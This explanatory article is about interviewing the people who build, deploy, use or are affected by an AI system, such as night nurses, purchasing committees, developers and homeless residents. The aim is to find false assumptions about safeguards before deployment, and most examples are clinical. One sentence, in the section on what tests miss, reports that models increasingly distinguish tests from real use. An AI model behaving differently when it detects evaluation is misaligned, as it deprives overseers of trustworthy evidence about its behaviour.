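# Interviewing the people who build, deploy and use an AI system to find false assumptions before harm occurs

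## What is a faulty assumption about an AI system, and why interview people to find it?

Organisations deploy AI systems based on beliefs about what the software does, who will use it and what will catch its mistakes. Some of those beliefs are false, and often a nurse, a caseworker or a database administrator could have corrected them, but nobody asked. Interviewing such people before a system goes live is one way to find the false beliefs while they are still easy to fix. The practice borrows from safety engineering, ergonomics (the study of people at work) and qualitative social research, and much of what researchers know about it comes from hospitals.

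Suppose a hospital buys software that reads patients' vital signs and blood results and raises an alert when someone seems to be getting worse. The committee that approves the purchase knows that many of the alerts are false alarms, but it expects a nurse to check every alert and call a doctor for the real ones. Nobody on the committee has asked the nurses whether they can do this. At night, two nurses look after twenty-eight patients, and they are seldom at the desk, where the alerts appear on a screen.

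The *model* in this story is only the software that turns measurements into a risk score. The *AI system* is the model together with its data feeds, interface, safeguards and working procedure, so it includes the desk screen and the night rota. A *safeguard* is anything meant to stop a model's error or misuse from causing harm; here it is the nurse's check. *Front-line staff* are the people who act on the output in their daily work, such as nurses, doctors or caseworkers. They are among the *deployment stakeholders*, meaning everyone who builds, buys, installs, runs or uses the system in a particular place, or is affected by it there.

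Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, also counts people and institutions as parts of an AI system and treats safety as a property of the whole. The idea comes from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that highly reliable parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. One of Dobbe's cases is the 2016 crash in which a Tesla failed to brake for a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The car's automation could not identify the truck. The driver was supposed to be the safeguard, but US investigators found that the car's design had let drivers disengage from driving for long stretches.

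The committee's belief about the nurses is an *assumption*, something people take as true in support of a conclusion, whether or not anyone has stated it. The assumption's *target* is the conclusion it supports, in this case that the system is safe to switch on. *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues, 2025) takes this usage from the philosophy of argument, where a false assumption weakens the support for its target.

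Nobody can call an assumption faulty without naming the target. Suppose the hospital ran the model silently for three months, storing the scores and showing them to no one. The belief that a nurse checks every alert would still be false, but nothing would depend on it. If the nurses check nine alerts in ten, that is enough for the target "the alerts will be a useful prompt" but far too few for "no real alert will go unanswered". A false assumption also doesn't prove the target false. The ward may be safe for a reason the committee never considered, such as a doctor who walks round every two hours. But the committee has lost its own reason for thinking the ward is safe, and it needs another before it switches anything on.

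### Work as imagined and work as done

The committee was probably not careless, since people generally do the same when they plan other people's work. Safety researchers distinguish *work as imagined*, the procedure as designers and managers describe it, from *work as done*, the procedure as staff carry it out. *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?* (Hollnagel, 2017) traces the distinction to French ergonomics in the 1950s and describes work as imagined as a set of explicit or implicit assumptions about how work should go.

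His everyday example is planning one's own working day. Someone arrives in the morning with a plan for what to finish by evening and in what order, and by eleven a phone call has disrupted the order. This does little damage, because the person who made the plan sees it fail and can change the plan or the work on the spot. Someone who plans for others does so in another place and at an earlier time, often in a hurry and with incomplete or outdated information, and has little chance to see the plan fail and revise it.

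Hollnagel adds that the imagined work depends on an imagined world, the conditions the planner assumes. The committee wrote down that "a nurse will check every alert" but none of the conditions this requires: a nurse within sight of the screen, a few free minutes, and no more alerts than one person can get through.

Hollnagel and Clay-Williams value the two terms because people can use them without declaring one side right and the other wrong. Managers have long assumed that the procedure is right and the workers are breaking it, a habit Hollnagel traces to the work studies of early scientific management. A nurse who skips an alert about a patient she examined five minutes ago has departed from the procedure, but the patient may be no worse off. If an interviewer treats every departure as misconduct, people will soon stop mentioning them.

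Staff seldom volunteer this information. *Bridging the Gap between Work-as-Imagined and Work-as-Done* (Deutsch, 2017) observes that healthcare workers often get necessary tasks done despite obstacles, without reporting or fixing the obstacles. Managers are less likely to learn about these problems when staff cope well with them.

### What tests, documents and incident reports miss

Testing the model without interviewing people can show how many deteriorating patients it flags, but a team tests only what it thinks to test. If nobody doubted that nurses would respond to the flags, the test won't check whether they do. In *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch*, Habli, Sujan and Lawton (2024) imagine a hospital much like the one above, where a company is selling an AI that recognises deteriorating patients. The company bases its pitch on accuracy, regulatory approval and use in other hospitals. They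 object that older tools without AI already identify many of these patients, and that staff do not always escalate treatment in response. If the response is the bottleneck, a more accurate model improves a step that already worked. They describe the general mistake as confusing performance with safety.

General-purpose AI, the kind behind chatbots, has a further problem: results on tests before deployment do not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the real world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by a team under Yoshua Bengio, calls this an "evaluation gap". Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so even a well-chosen test may not show how a model will behave once deployed.

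Documents have a different weakness. A safety file records what its writer believed, so an auditor who reads "a nurse checks every alert" there still doesn't know whether nurses do. Patient records are closer to events, but Deutsch points out that they depend on the skill and memory of whoever fills them in, how awkward the form is, and how long after the event it is filled in. The notes must also serve billing and legal purposes.

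Incident reports come from practice, but they come late, because somebody first has to notice that something went wrong, connect it with the software and write it down. An unopened alert hardly counts as an incident until a patient is harmed. The reports can also contain very little information. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports about AI devices that US regulators received between 2010 and 2023. None gave the location of the event, 73% did not indicate whether the reporter was a health professional, and 32% had no date. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the events. Two reports were labelled "death", but the accompanying text in both gave no reason to blame the device.

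Details of where and when an incident happened, and who was there, would expose a false belief about a ward at night. The nurse who knows these details is also not required to report them. US rules require manufacturers to report, but reporting is optional for clinicians, patients and carers, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*.

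Watching the ward is sometimes a better choice than interviewing, though people change what they do when they know someone is watching. Deutsch thinks that simulation, in which staff rehearse a task with a manikin, may come closest to work as done, particularly for uncommon events. She also quotes a review of methods for detecting patient safety problems, which found that they "overlap very little in the safety problems they detect". This is the best argument for interviewing, which is useful if it finds problems the other methods miss, even if they work better overall.

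### What an interview adds, and what it cannot do

*Medication errors with electronic prescribing (eP)* (Savage, Cornford and colleagues, 2010) allows an unusually direct comparison between reviewing records and interviewing people, though it studied an older technology without AI. The technology was a computer system for ordering and recording medicines at one English hospital. A pharmacist reviewed the records of 75 patients and found 85 errors. Researchers also interviewed 26 staff and 19 patients. They did not ask the staff directly about errors, but still heard 69 accounts of possible ones.

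Both methods found most types of error, but three types came only from the interviews. Doctors could prescribe for the wrong patient after a scrolling slip, or pick the neighbouring drug on a menu, such as methotrexate instead of methotrimeprazine. Urgent one-off doses were also not given because the order "fell off the screen", meaning that it sat below the regular medicines and nobody saw it without paging down. A nurse could have corrected the false assumption that nurses see every order on the list.

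The interviews had a serious gap as well. Nobody described a harmful interaction between two drugs, although the records contained interactions, including one that had injured a patient. This is probably because doctors can't report an interaction they don't know about. Interviewees also often described what might happen, with no particular drug or case in mind.

The comparison somewhat favours the interviews. The records covered patients admitted to each ward in a single month, whereas staff could draw on two years or more of using the system, which may partly explain why the interviews did well at finding rare errors. The interviews also saved less effort than the staff figures alone suggest. Staff interviews took about 11 researcher-days, compared with about 20 for the records, but two researchers then spent another three days on the patients, and Savage and colleagues could not total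 the time for analysis.

An interview therefore yields a claim that still has to be checked. Suppose a nurse in the invented hospital says, "At night we don't look at that screen until we do the paperwork at four." The ward's existing alarms appear on the same screen and leave timestamps, so the hospital can compare when each alarm fired with when somebody opened it. If the usual gap is three minutes, the nurse was mistaken or untypical, but if it is four hours, the safeguard is missing at night. Safety engineers can place such a claim in a wider analysis with formal methods such as STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which they use to find unsafe actions and the mistaken beliefs behind them.

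Interviews held before deployment can't establish how nurses will treat the new alerts, because no nurse has yet worked with them. A nurse's prediction is still work as imagined, although she is better placed to imagine it. Her account of last night and of the alarms the ward already has is much better evidence.

### Attitudes, explanations and searches for false beliefs

Researchers interview staff about AI for three different purposes, which are easy to confuse because the studies look alike. Most record interviews with a few dozen clinicians and produce a list of themes.

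Many interview studies aim to measure attitudes, and would ask a nurse how she feels about software that predicts deterioration. *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Huotari, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 26 qualitative studies of health staff other than physicians, nearly all of which concern perceptions, attitudes or expectations. In one, 18 midwives in Turkey gave their opinions on the future of AI in midwifery. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, a study of cancer care, staff described themselves as "generally satisfied" and "happy we have it". Such findings help a manager who wants to know whether staff will resist a tool, but they are little help in judging whether its alerts work as a safeguard, because a nurse can be happy with alerts she never opens.

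Other researchers want to explain a rollout after it has happened, and would ask the nurse why the ward stopped using the alerts. These interviews do uncover false beliefs. *Stakeholder Perspectives of Clinical Artificial Intelligence Implementation* (Hogg, Al-Zubaidy and colleagues, 2023) cites clinicians who consulted an electronic decision aid only when they were confused or had a difficult case, so anyone who assumed they would use it for every patient would have been wrong. But by the time of such interviews, the tool is already running and the people answering know how things turned out. Hollnagel complains that investigations after the fact tend to regress into "if only they had done X" stories.

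The remaining purpose is to search for false beliefs before the system goes live. An interviewer would ask, "When an alarm went off last night, where were you, and what did you do next?" This is an *elicitation interview*, designed to draw out knowledge that a person uses but would not volunteer or has never put into words. In *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in real settings, evaluators first gather the written rules and unwritten know-how of the people closest to a deployment. They then condense this material into a named risk, behaviour or value on which decision makers need evidence. In the paper's worked example, from education, stakeholders worry about over-reliance on a chatbot. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) describes a similar step, in which decision makers, users, operators, people the system may affect and those who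 oversee it all contribute before anyone decides what to evaluate.

Published searches of this kind are scarce compared with the other two. Of the 111 studies that Hogg and colleagues reviewed, 56 dealt with tools in clinical use, 24 with simulated tools and 31 with hypothetical ones. These categories describe the tool, not the study's purpose, so they give only a rough idea of the balance. Another review, *Inclusion of Clinicians in the Development and Evaluation of Clinical Artificial Intelligence*, found 30 articles by the product's designers, four by third parties after a launch and ten about purely hypothetical tools. Designers do consult clinicians early, but a team asking about its own product has less reason than an outsider to look for grounds not to launch it.

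The choice of interviewees also limits what interviews can reveal. Health professionals supplied 70% of the excerpts that Hogg and colleagues analysed, developers 7.7% and health care managers and leaders 7.5%. A nurse can describe the night shift, but she may not know that a committee approved the system because it assumed she would check every alert. Someone has to interview both the nurse and the committee members to compare that assumption with what happens on the shift.

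## Who should be interviewed, and what does each role know?

Besides the night nurse and the purchasing committee, the invented hospital needs to hear from the person who decided what the risk score should predict, the person who trained the model, the person who connected it to the hospital's computers, and the patients who live with the result. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) lists whom to interview and what to ask each of them. The list is for outside assessors, who would ideally return after each stage of a system's development.

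### Six roles and seven stages

The protocol names six roles. *Leaders* set goals and policy and decide whether to go ahead. *Designers* turn a practical problem into a technical one, and may be product managers or subject experts as well as engineers. *Developers* prepare the data and train the model. *Deployers* pilot the model and fit it into existing work and computer systems. *End-users* act on the output, so this group includes most front-line staff. *Impacted communities* are the people the system affects, together with their advocates. One person may hold several roles.

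It also divides a system's life into seven stages. The first, "value proposition", is about whether the problem is worth solving with AI, and the second, "problem formulation", is about turning it into something a computer can predict. The other five, in order, are data collection and processing, statistical modelling, testing and validation, deployment, and monitoring.

An interviewer with an hour or two can't question everyone closely about everything. Kim and colleagues therefore use a responsibility matrix, a grid with a row for each role and a column for each stage. Each cell records how much responsibility that role had at that stage, and the interviewer probes more closely where responsibility was greater. Kim and colleagues leave the cells blank because the levels vary between systems, though they expect developers to rank high on statistical modelling in many systems. The interviewer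 may also probe a stage ranked low in the grid because of what people say in the interview.

In the protocol, interviewers ask leaders questions such as "Did you formally assess the value of this AI system?" and "What would cause you to shut the AI system down?" They ask developers, "How did you handle missing values?" and deployers, "How do you know when to roll back the model?" The main question for end-users is "How do you use the output of the model to make a decision?" Interviewers ask people in impacted communities, "How do you think this model can impact you?"

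Everyone also answers a common set of questions, mostly about who was responsible for what and who should have been. Deployers get eleven main questions of their own, leaders ten, developers nine and designers eight. But impacted communities get only two, and end-users get one, with two follow-ups if time permits.

This division of time is poor for finding false beliefs about safeguards, because the matrix assigns questions by responsibility, and the person responsible for a decision often doesn't see whether it worked. An interviewer who uses the protocol at the invented hospital should probably give the night nurse at least as much time as the committee.

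### Two pilots and six outside experts

Kim and colleagues tried the protocol on two real systems. The first was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, which had withdrawn it before the interviews began. They spoke to four employees, who between them had worked as leaders, designers, developers and deployers. The designer said the team had been "building something that no one was asking for". A leader blamed the business's eagerness to show it was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the tool was technically feasible. The tool was poorly received in testing and was never deployed.

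Such interviews ought to catch assumptions like "the staff want this tool", and talking to a few users early might have saved the firm a lot of money. But these interviews revealed the assumption only after the project had failed. They also included no end-users, so the account of what users wanted comes from the people who built the tool. Even the leader's explanation is partly second-hand, because the leader joined later to sort out modelling difficulties and had no part in the original decision.

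The second pilot covered a tool for allocating housing assistance that a public agency was still testing. The seven interviewees were a leader, three end-users and three technical staff who had each worked as designer, developer and deployer. One end-user wanted concrete information about the model's downstream effects but had no way to get it. This matters for safety because a caseworker who never learns what happened to people can't notice that the model ranked them badly. The interviews also showed that knowledge is lost quickly. Three successive teams had worked on the tool, and the same end-user had trouble remembering the earlier stages.

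Neither pilot included anyone from an impacted community, so in the housing case nobody who needed housing was interviewed about a tool for deciding who gets it. The end-user who had trouble remembering found some of the questions far outside their usual way of thinking, and doubted that people in need of housing would understand them "at all". Kim and colleagues list impacted communities among the people to interview in future work. The researchers did not collect the data, performance results or documentation for either system, so they could not check what interviewees told them.

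Six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance then judged the method from a ten-minute presentation, without using it. They came from financial services, the car industry and a non-profit. Most thought that the roles and stages covered real systems well. Three suggested changes for organisations that use another company's model, such as adding "integrators" to the list of roles. Most hospitals that buy AI would need such changes. One expert found the method too high-level, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. Three expected that assessors with different skills or judgment might make errors, which one of them thought could be "quite severe". One could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assessors. The experts were judging whether the method looks complete and usable, and nobody has yet shown that it reduces harm.

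### Can affected people answer such questions?

*Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (Kuo, Jones and colleagues, 2023) gives good reason to think they can, if the interviewer explains the system first. The researchers studied a housing tool that a US county had already used for more than two years, and spoke to twelve people who were or had been homeless, four county workers who ran the tool and five staff of non-profit services. Neither paper connects this tool with the one in the pilot.

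The researchers met each person alone and showed them comic strips, each about one part of the tool's design. A strip presented a decision the developers had faced and left a panel blank for the participant's own idea. The last panel then showed what the county had done. Between strips, the researchers shared anonymous comments from other participants, so a homeless person could disagree with a county worker without meeting face to face.

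The tool predicts whether someone who stays homeless will, within a year, make more than four emergency room visits, have a mental health hospital stay or go to jail. It gives a higher priority score to people for whom these events are more likely. County workers pointed out that some people go to the emergency room to get out of the cold. One worker described a person who goes every week and then stops because they have moved into a tent, where their health is probably worse. A formerly homeless man had gone to hospital in pain and left after staff searched him for the third time. People who avoid hospitals for such reasons leave fewer records, so the tool can score them as having less need.

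People whom some in the county had thought unable to comment on an algorithm identified a belief that someone can check: that few recorded visits mean little danger. None of this establishes how many scores were wrong.

### Disagreements about an infusion pump

When people in different roles discuss the same device, conflicts between their assumptions emerge. For *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Sujan, White and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 people about an AI-controlled infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a vein. Four had been intensive-care patients, 13 worked at the same English hospital, five developed technology and four worked in regulation or standards.

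The interviewees discussed an imaginary insulin pump for a diabetic patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At present a nurse checks about 70 pieces of information by hand, starts a pump and adjusts the dose as blood sugar changes. In the most advanced version of the scenario, the pump measures blood sugar continuously and changes the dose itself within set limits.

Several people expected this to free nurses for other care. An intensive-care nurse thought it "would probably only free up seconds", because she checks the pumps while she is assessing the patient. Walking over to a pump also gives her a chance to look at the patient and talk to them. If she is right, the new pump would save very little time and might remove a safeguard that nobody had listed.

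They also disagreed about supervision. One developer counted on nurses to supervise the system as a safeguard, comparing their new job to monitoring "a nuclear power plant, in a control room". A member of the hospital's education staff worried that colleagues would "trust it too much", glance at the pump and assume all was well. Sujan and colleagues partly agree with the educator, noting that people are poorly suited to passive monitoring over long periods.

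All four patients valued the company of nurses, largely for comfort, and one said they would feel lost with only machines, however well the machines worked. The intensive-care nurse had a clinical reason for staying close. She can sometimes tell by looking at a patient that they are about to get worse, before any number shows it.

The developers disagreed among themselves about regulation. One thought that the existing procedures for medical devices should apply to AI unchanged, while another wanted regulators to get used to software that keeps changing. The regulators accepted that approval would have to become more continuous, but expected developers to prove their competence. Some interviewees welcomed the pump's detailed logs because they would help investigators after an accident, but a nurse wondered who would be blamed if a patient died: "Is it good enough to say well the pump didn't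 tell me?"

These interviews lasted 20 to 45 minutes, and several of the positions above were each held by one person. All the positions are predictions, since nobody had used the pump. A disagreement like the one about time is still useful to a hospital, which can watch nurses use the existing pumps to find out who is right.

### What each role can correct, and what it may get wrong

Kim and colleagues define the roles but do not say which false beliefs each can correct. The table is inferred from their definitions, and its examples about the hospital buying deterioration alerts are made up.

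| Role | A false belief it can correct in others | A false belief it may hold itself |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | "The alerts are an optional extra, so missing one doesn't matter." | "A nurse checks every alert." |
| Designers | "The score measures how ill the patient is." (It predicts transfer to intensive care.) | "Nurses will see the alerts on the desk screen." |
| Developers | "The model has read the whole patient record." | "The time on a measurement is the time someone took it." |
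| Deployers | "The score updates as soon as a blood result is ready." | "Nobody has complained, so the alerts must be working." |
| End-users | "Someone is always near the screen." | "No alert means that the patient is stable." |
| Impacted communities | "Patients will speak up if they feel worse." | "The hospital wouldn't use it if it weren't safe." |

Interviews support some of these pairings. Developers tend to miss what their data means outside the database, as the emergency room visits show. End-users often don't know how the system works. The county workers whom Kuo and colleagues interviewed used the housing tool every day, but nobody would tell them how it calculated a score, so they made up their own theories. A worker's account of which people get surprising scores is therefore more reliable than her explanation of why.

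*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) analyses feedback from clinicians on AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. It warns that silence does not mean a lack of safety concerns, since doctors may correct an error without reporting it. Deployers who judge safety by complaints, which are easy to count, can therefore miss these errors. Some patients whom Sujan and colleagues interviewed assumed that any technology in use must be safe, and one attributed this to trust in the National Health Service.

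There is less evidence on leaders and designers. The tagging tool shows that a project can go ahead on a wrong belief about what users want, but the person who admitted this was a designer, so a job title is only a rough guide to what somebody knows.

### Choosing the people

A sensible way to choose whom to interview within each role is to start with the handovers, the points where a person or a machine passes work to someone else, because each side is likely to make assumptions about the other. *Risk Discovery Protocol for AI Assurance* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) includes a question that helps to list them: "Where and how are humans involved in the AI solution workflow?" Staff at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, put this question to their client. The client's answer describes the work as the client imagines it, so the interviewer should then interview people on both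 sides of each handover. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* covers both the nurses who reviewed warnings from a sepsis system at Duke University and the emergency doctors they called.

Ward and colleagues also record the basis of each concern a client raises, such as direct observation, policy, habit or an instruction from above. This can also help interviewers choose whom to interview next. If someone says "we were told to", for example, they can interview whoever gave the instruction.

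Night staff should be interviewed because fewer people are around at night to make a safeguard work. This is an inference from how wards run, but there is direct evidence about temporary staff. In *Locum doctor working and quality and safety*, Ferguson, Stringer and colleagues (2024) heard from 130 people, including temporary doctors, permanent staff and patients. Temporary doctors said they started work with minimal induction and restricted access to computer systems. One had signed up with four hospitals and found that the code for paging a colleague differed at each one. The study isn't about AI, but an alert that tells a doctor to call the critical care team is no use if the doctor doesn't know how. Agency nurses may be no better prepared. *Induction and Rapid Orientation of Agency Nursing Staff in the Hospital Setting* reviews earlier studies and finds no clear pattern in how hospitals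 introduce these nurses to the work. An interviewer who sees only permanent day staff could easily conclude that everyone has been trained.

People who have stopped using a tool are easy to miss, because a manager asked to suggest interviewees will naturally think of current users. For *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026) surveyed 598 family doctors, of whom 240 used an AI scribe and 136 had stopped using one. Those who had stopped were more likely than current users to see risks in the technology, but 65% of them meant to use a scribe again. Their most common reasons for stopping were a lack of support from their practice (32%) and worries about legal liability (28%), and only 10% cited a lack of benefit. A hospital that blamed poor software for the drop in use could therefore be fixing the wrong problem.

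People who never started using a system are a separate group from those who gave up on it. In one US health system, about half of the staff with access to an ambient scribe had tried it by the end of the study. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* reports that some of the others didn't know they had it, lacked the right phone or had no time to set it up. People who tried it and gave up complained of errors, long-winded notes and drafts that took longer to edit than a note took to write. The reasons for never starting expose false beliefs about the rollout, while the complaints expose false beliefs about the product. A few users who have never sent feedback are also worth interviewing.

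A hospital might also overlook the vendor's support staff. The reason to interview them is again an inference: they hear the same complaint from many customers, each of which may think its problem is unique. They also know how long a fix takes. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, an evaluation in England, describes users who had trouble changing the scribe's templates because the supplier had to validate and test each change first. A support engineer could have warned anyone who assumed "we can adjust it once it's running". Support staff work for the company selling the product, so the interviewer should ask them for examples and check those with another customer.

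### When to stop

Researchers usually stop interviewing at *saturation*, which *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* describes as the point when new data add little or nothing to the answer. Squire, Giombi and colleagues (2024), in *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews*, measured when this happened in five US health studies of 30 to 70 interviews each. They counted codes, the labels that researchers attach to ideas in a transcript. Each study had used 90% of its codes after 15 to 23 interviews, but the last new codes appeared in or near the final interview.

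Ninety percent is probably enough for a study of attitudes, but in a search for false beliefs, the missing 10% may include the one that matters. In the five studies, between 44% and 64% of the late codes applied to only one interview. In a hospital, that interview might be with the database administrator who knows that blood results stop arriving during midnight maintenance.

Choosing interviewees carefully is more efficient than interviewing more people at random. If a fraction *p* of a large group knows about a problem, and the interviewer picks *n* people at random, the chance of reaching at least one who knows is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose only the night nurses know that nobody watches the screen, and they make up a tenth of the nursing staff. The interviewer would need 29 random interviews for a 95% chance of meeting one of them, but only one interview if they used the rota to choose a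 night nurse. Squire and colleagues point out that this kind of calculation requires knowing in advance how common each theme is. An interviewer looking for unknown problems does not know this. The calculation also assumes that the person who knows about the problem will mention it.

A workable rule, though no study has tested it, is to count interviews separately for each role and shift. The interviewer first speaks to people on both sides of every handover and in each of the easily missed groups. Within a group, the interviewer can reasonably stop after two interviews in a row reveal no new belief that affects the decision to switch the system on. If the last interview does reveal one, the interviewer should find someone else who would know about it, even if that person wasn't on any list.

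## What should the interviewer ask?

An interviewer usually learns more by asking what somebody did on a particular day, then working out what they took for granted, than by asking "What are you assuming?" The direct question works badly because people disagree about what an assumption is and seldom notice beliefs they have never had reason to doubt.

### Why people can't simply list their assumptions

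Mothilal and colleagues interviewed 22 people who work on AI, for about an hour each. Thirteen were engineers or data scientists, five were managers, and the others included a designer and an ethicist. They first asked each person about their own projects. They then showed everyone passages based on the documentation of three language models (PaLM 2, BLOOM and Llama 2) and asked them to think aloud about what the writers had assumed. They added the passages because direct questions can miss assumptions that people don't know they hold.

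Participants defined "assumption" in very different ways. Some meant fixed starting points that lay outside their work, while others meant choices about data, the model or business goals. One developer's most basic assumption was that numbers can model human behaviour, because otherwise "there's no work". People are unlikely to list a belief as doubtful if their project depends on it. The researchers introduced the subject to many participants by asking about "givens", the things a person takes for granted. Other interviewers could do the same, though the study didn't compare this wording with asking about "assumptions".

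Participants often noticed an assumption only after a surprise. A technical lead said the team checked which inputs mattered most, and whether the answer had leaked into the data, only after a model did much better than expected. A lead data scientist said that such inquiries tend to start when results have unexpected consequences for the business. This suggests asking developers, "When did the model last do better than you expected, and what did you find?" The question won't uncover a failing safeguard if the failure hasn't surprised anyone yet.

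Some organisations replaced the discussion of assumptions with forms and scores. A designer who worked with state organisations described a risk questionnaire that required teams to write a plan for controlling each risk. Staff objected that a team could propose a horrific system and still pass by promising to fix it. Another participant wanted software that would check every assumption automatically and produce a score. So when an interviewee answers with a number, the interviewer should ask what somebody counted to get it.

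Written records were a poor substitute for asking people about their assumptions. Some participants noted assumptions in change logs or tracking software, but usually as short statements without reasons. One technical lead rewrote each assumption until it was simple and clear, then forgot what they originally had in mind. An interviewer who finds "data assumed complete" in a log should ask whoever wrote it what would go wrong if the data were incomplete.

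Mothilal and colleagues chose these 22 people from 52 volunteers, and none were front-line staff. Nurses may not have the same difficulties, but there is little reason to expect them to be better at listing beliefs they have never examined.

### Three follow-up questions

The study also proposes a form for writing an assumption down. It starts with the target and treats the assumption as a premise, a reason for believing the target. The form sorts premises by what they concern:

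- what the target means;
- why the chosen action is the appropriate one;
- how that action will achieve the target.

The person filling in the form also notes whether somebody stated the target and the premise or only implied them.

The worked example comes from the documentation of PaLM 2, a Google language model. A standard questionnaire asked whether the developers had prioritized any groups when recruiting annotators, the people who label data, and they answered "No". Mothilal and colleagues take the goal to be inclusive hiring and find three unstated premises in the answer. The developers may have believed that all groups are already equally represented, that doing nothing was better than adjusting the numbers, and that hiring is inclusive when nobody gets priority. Someone could reject any one of these premises and still accept the other two.

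An interviewer can turn the form into follow-up questions. For example, a member of the committee buying the deterioration alerts might say that a nurse checks every alert, so no real one will go unanswered.

The interviewer can ask "What do you count as answering an alert?" to find out whether people mean the same thing by it. The committee member may mean that a doctor has come to the bedside, while a nurse may mean that she has closed the alert on the screen.

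The interviewer can ask why the committee chose a nurse's check instead of a message to the doctor's phone or no check at all. The committee may have a good reason, such as doctors already getting too many messages. It may also have chosen the check because the vendor's other customers use one, in which case it has assumed that those customers' wards are similar to its own.

To find out whether the action works, the interviewer can ask, "Once the nurse has looked at the alert, how does the patient get help?" The committee member then has to describe how the nurse recognises the problem, how the nurse reaches a doctor, and how the doctor comes to the patient, and any of these steps could fail.

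Mothilal and colleagues have not evaluated their form, and it is useful only after someone has spotted an assumption. An interviewer needs a different kind of question to find one.

### Walking through one shift

The interviewer should ask about specific events. A nurse who is asked "How do you deal with alarms?" may describe the procedure, but "What happened with the first alarm last night?" is harder to answer from the training manual.

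The interviewer should choose a recent shift before knowing whether anything interesting happened on it, because the nurse would probably pick a memorable one. The nurse then describes the shift in order. At each step, the interviewer asks where she was, what she could see from there, what she did next and what else was waiting for her. If she says "usually" or "we're supposed to", the interviewer asks, "And last night?" The interviewer ends by comparing the shift with others, asking, "What was different from the night before?"

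Holding the interview on the ward helps, if patients' privacy allows it. A nurse standing at the desk can show that the screen faces the wall, which she might not think to mention in an office. The interviewer can also ask about objects, for example, "What is this handwritten list for?" Staff often make such lists because the official system doesn't give them what they need.

For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a research team in the United States combined observation with this kind of interview before showing clinicians any AI. Two researchers joined six critical care teams on their morning rounds in four hospitals to learn how staff dealt with sepsis, and in particular what staff found uncertain. After each round, the researchers interviewed one or more of the people they had watched, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. If there was time, they also asked interviewees to talk through the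 treatment decision for two written patient cases.

An interviewer who has watched the round can ask about a real event, such as "You looked at the blood result and then went back to the patient. Why?" Everyone gets the same written cases, so differences between the answers come from the people interviewed, not their patients. The cases can also include a rare emergency that nobody saw that week. However, a nurse discussing a written case is only predicting what she would do.

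The study shows that busy intensive-care staff will give such interviews, but it did not test whether a walk-through finds more false beliefs than a list of general questions. The main reason to prefer a walk-through is the gap between work as imagined and work as done. Asking about last night should also discourage the hypothetical answers that Savage and colleagues often heard.

### The critical decision method

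A nurse may call a doctor to a patient before any alarm sounds. When asked how she knew, she may say only that the patient "didn't look right". The critical decision method is a way to get a fuller answer.

In the critical decision method, the interviewer asks prepared questions about a real, non-routine event that called for expertise (*Critical Decision Method*, a page on Gary Klein's website). Klein, a psychologist who studies how experts decide, developed the method with colleagues in the 1980s during a project on fire commanders for the US Army Research Institute. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) presents it as an extension of the critical incident technique, an older method of collecting accounts of important events.

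The interviewer goes over the same incident several times, usually four, with a different aim each time.

1. The nurse tells the story. The interviewer asks, "Can you think of a night when you had to decide whether a patient was getting worse?" and lets her tell it without interruption. The incident should be one in which her own decision mattered.

2. They build a timeline. The interviewer tells the story back, and she corrects it. Gaps often become obvious here: "The alarm went off at ten past two and you called the doctor at ten to three. What happened in between?" They also mark each point at which she could have acted differently.

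3. They go back to each of those points for detail. "What did you see, hear or smell?" "What did you think was wrong?" "What were you hoping to achieve?" "What else did you consider?" The aim is to learn what she knew then, so the interviewer keeps asking her to leave out what she found out later.

4. They change the facts. "What if the alarm had stayed silent?" "What would a nurse in her first month have missed?" "Suppose the new software had given this patient a low score. Would you still have called?"

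The last question applies a tool that nobody has used yet to a real past event. The answer is still a prediction, but it concerns a particular patient at a particular hour. If the nurse says she would have waited, the alerts could delay help whenever the score is wrongly low. The committee may have assumed that the alerts could only add to what nurses already notice.

The best evidence for the method comes from expertise that textbooks had left out. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills*, describes how nurses in neonatal intensive care recognise necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease of newborn babies. It can begin with any of several small changes, all of which are likely to appear during a baby's stay even without the disease. Experienced nurses follow the changes over time and look for clusters. Militello found that nursing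 teaching materials did little to help beginners learn this.

Asking nurses how they judge a baby's condition can expose a false belief about a model. A developer may assume that the patient record contains everything the nurses use. If a nurse relies on a baby's colour or its reaction to her touch, and nobody records these, the developer is wrong. The interview also gives the developer a list of what is missing from the data.

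*The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing* reviews the method's use in nursing research and found 11 articles from eight studies. Five of the studies were about the cues and factors that nurses go by, including the signs of necrotising enterocolitis. The method is still in use. For *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method* (2026), researchers interviewed people about how they recognise sepsis and turned the answers into realistic scenarios for training nursing students.

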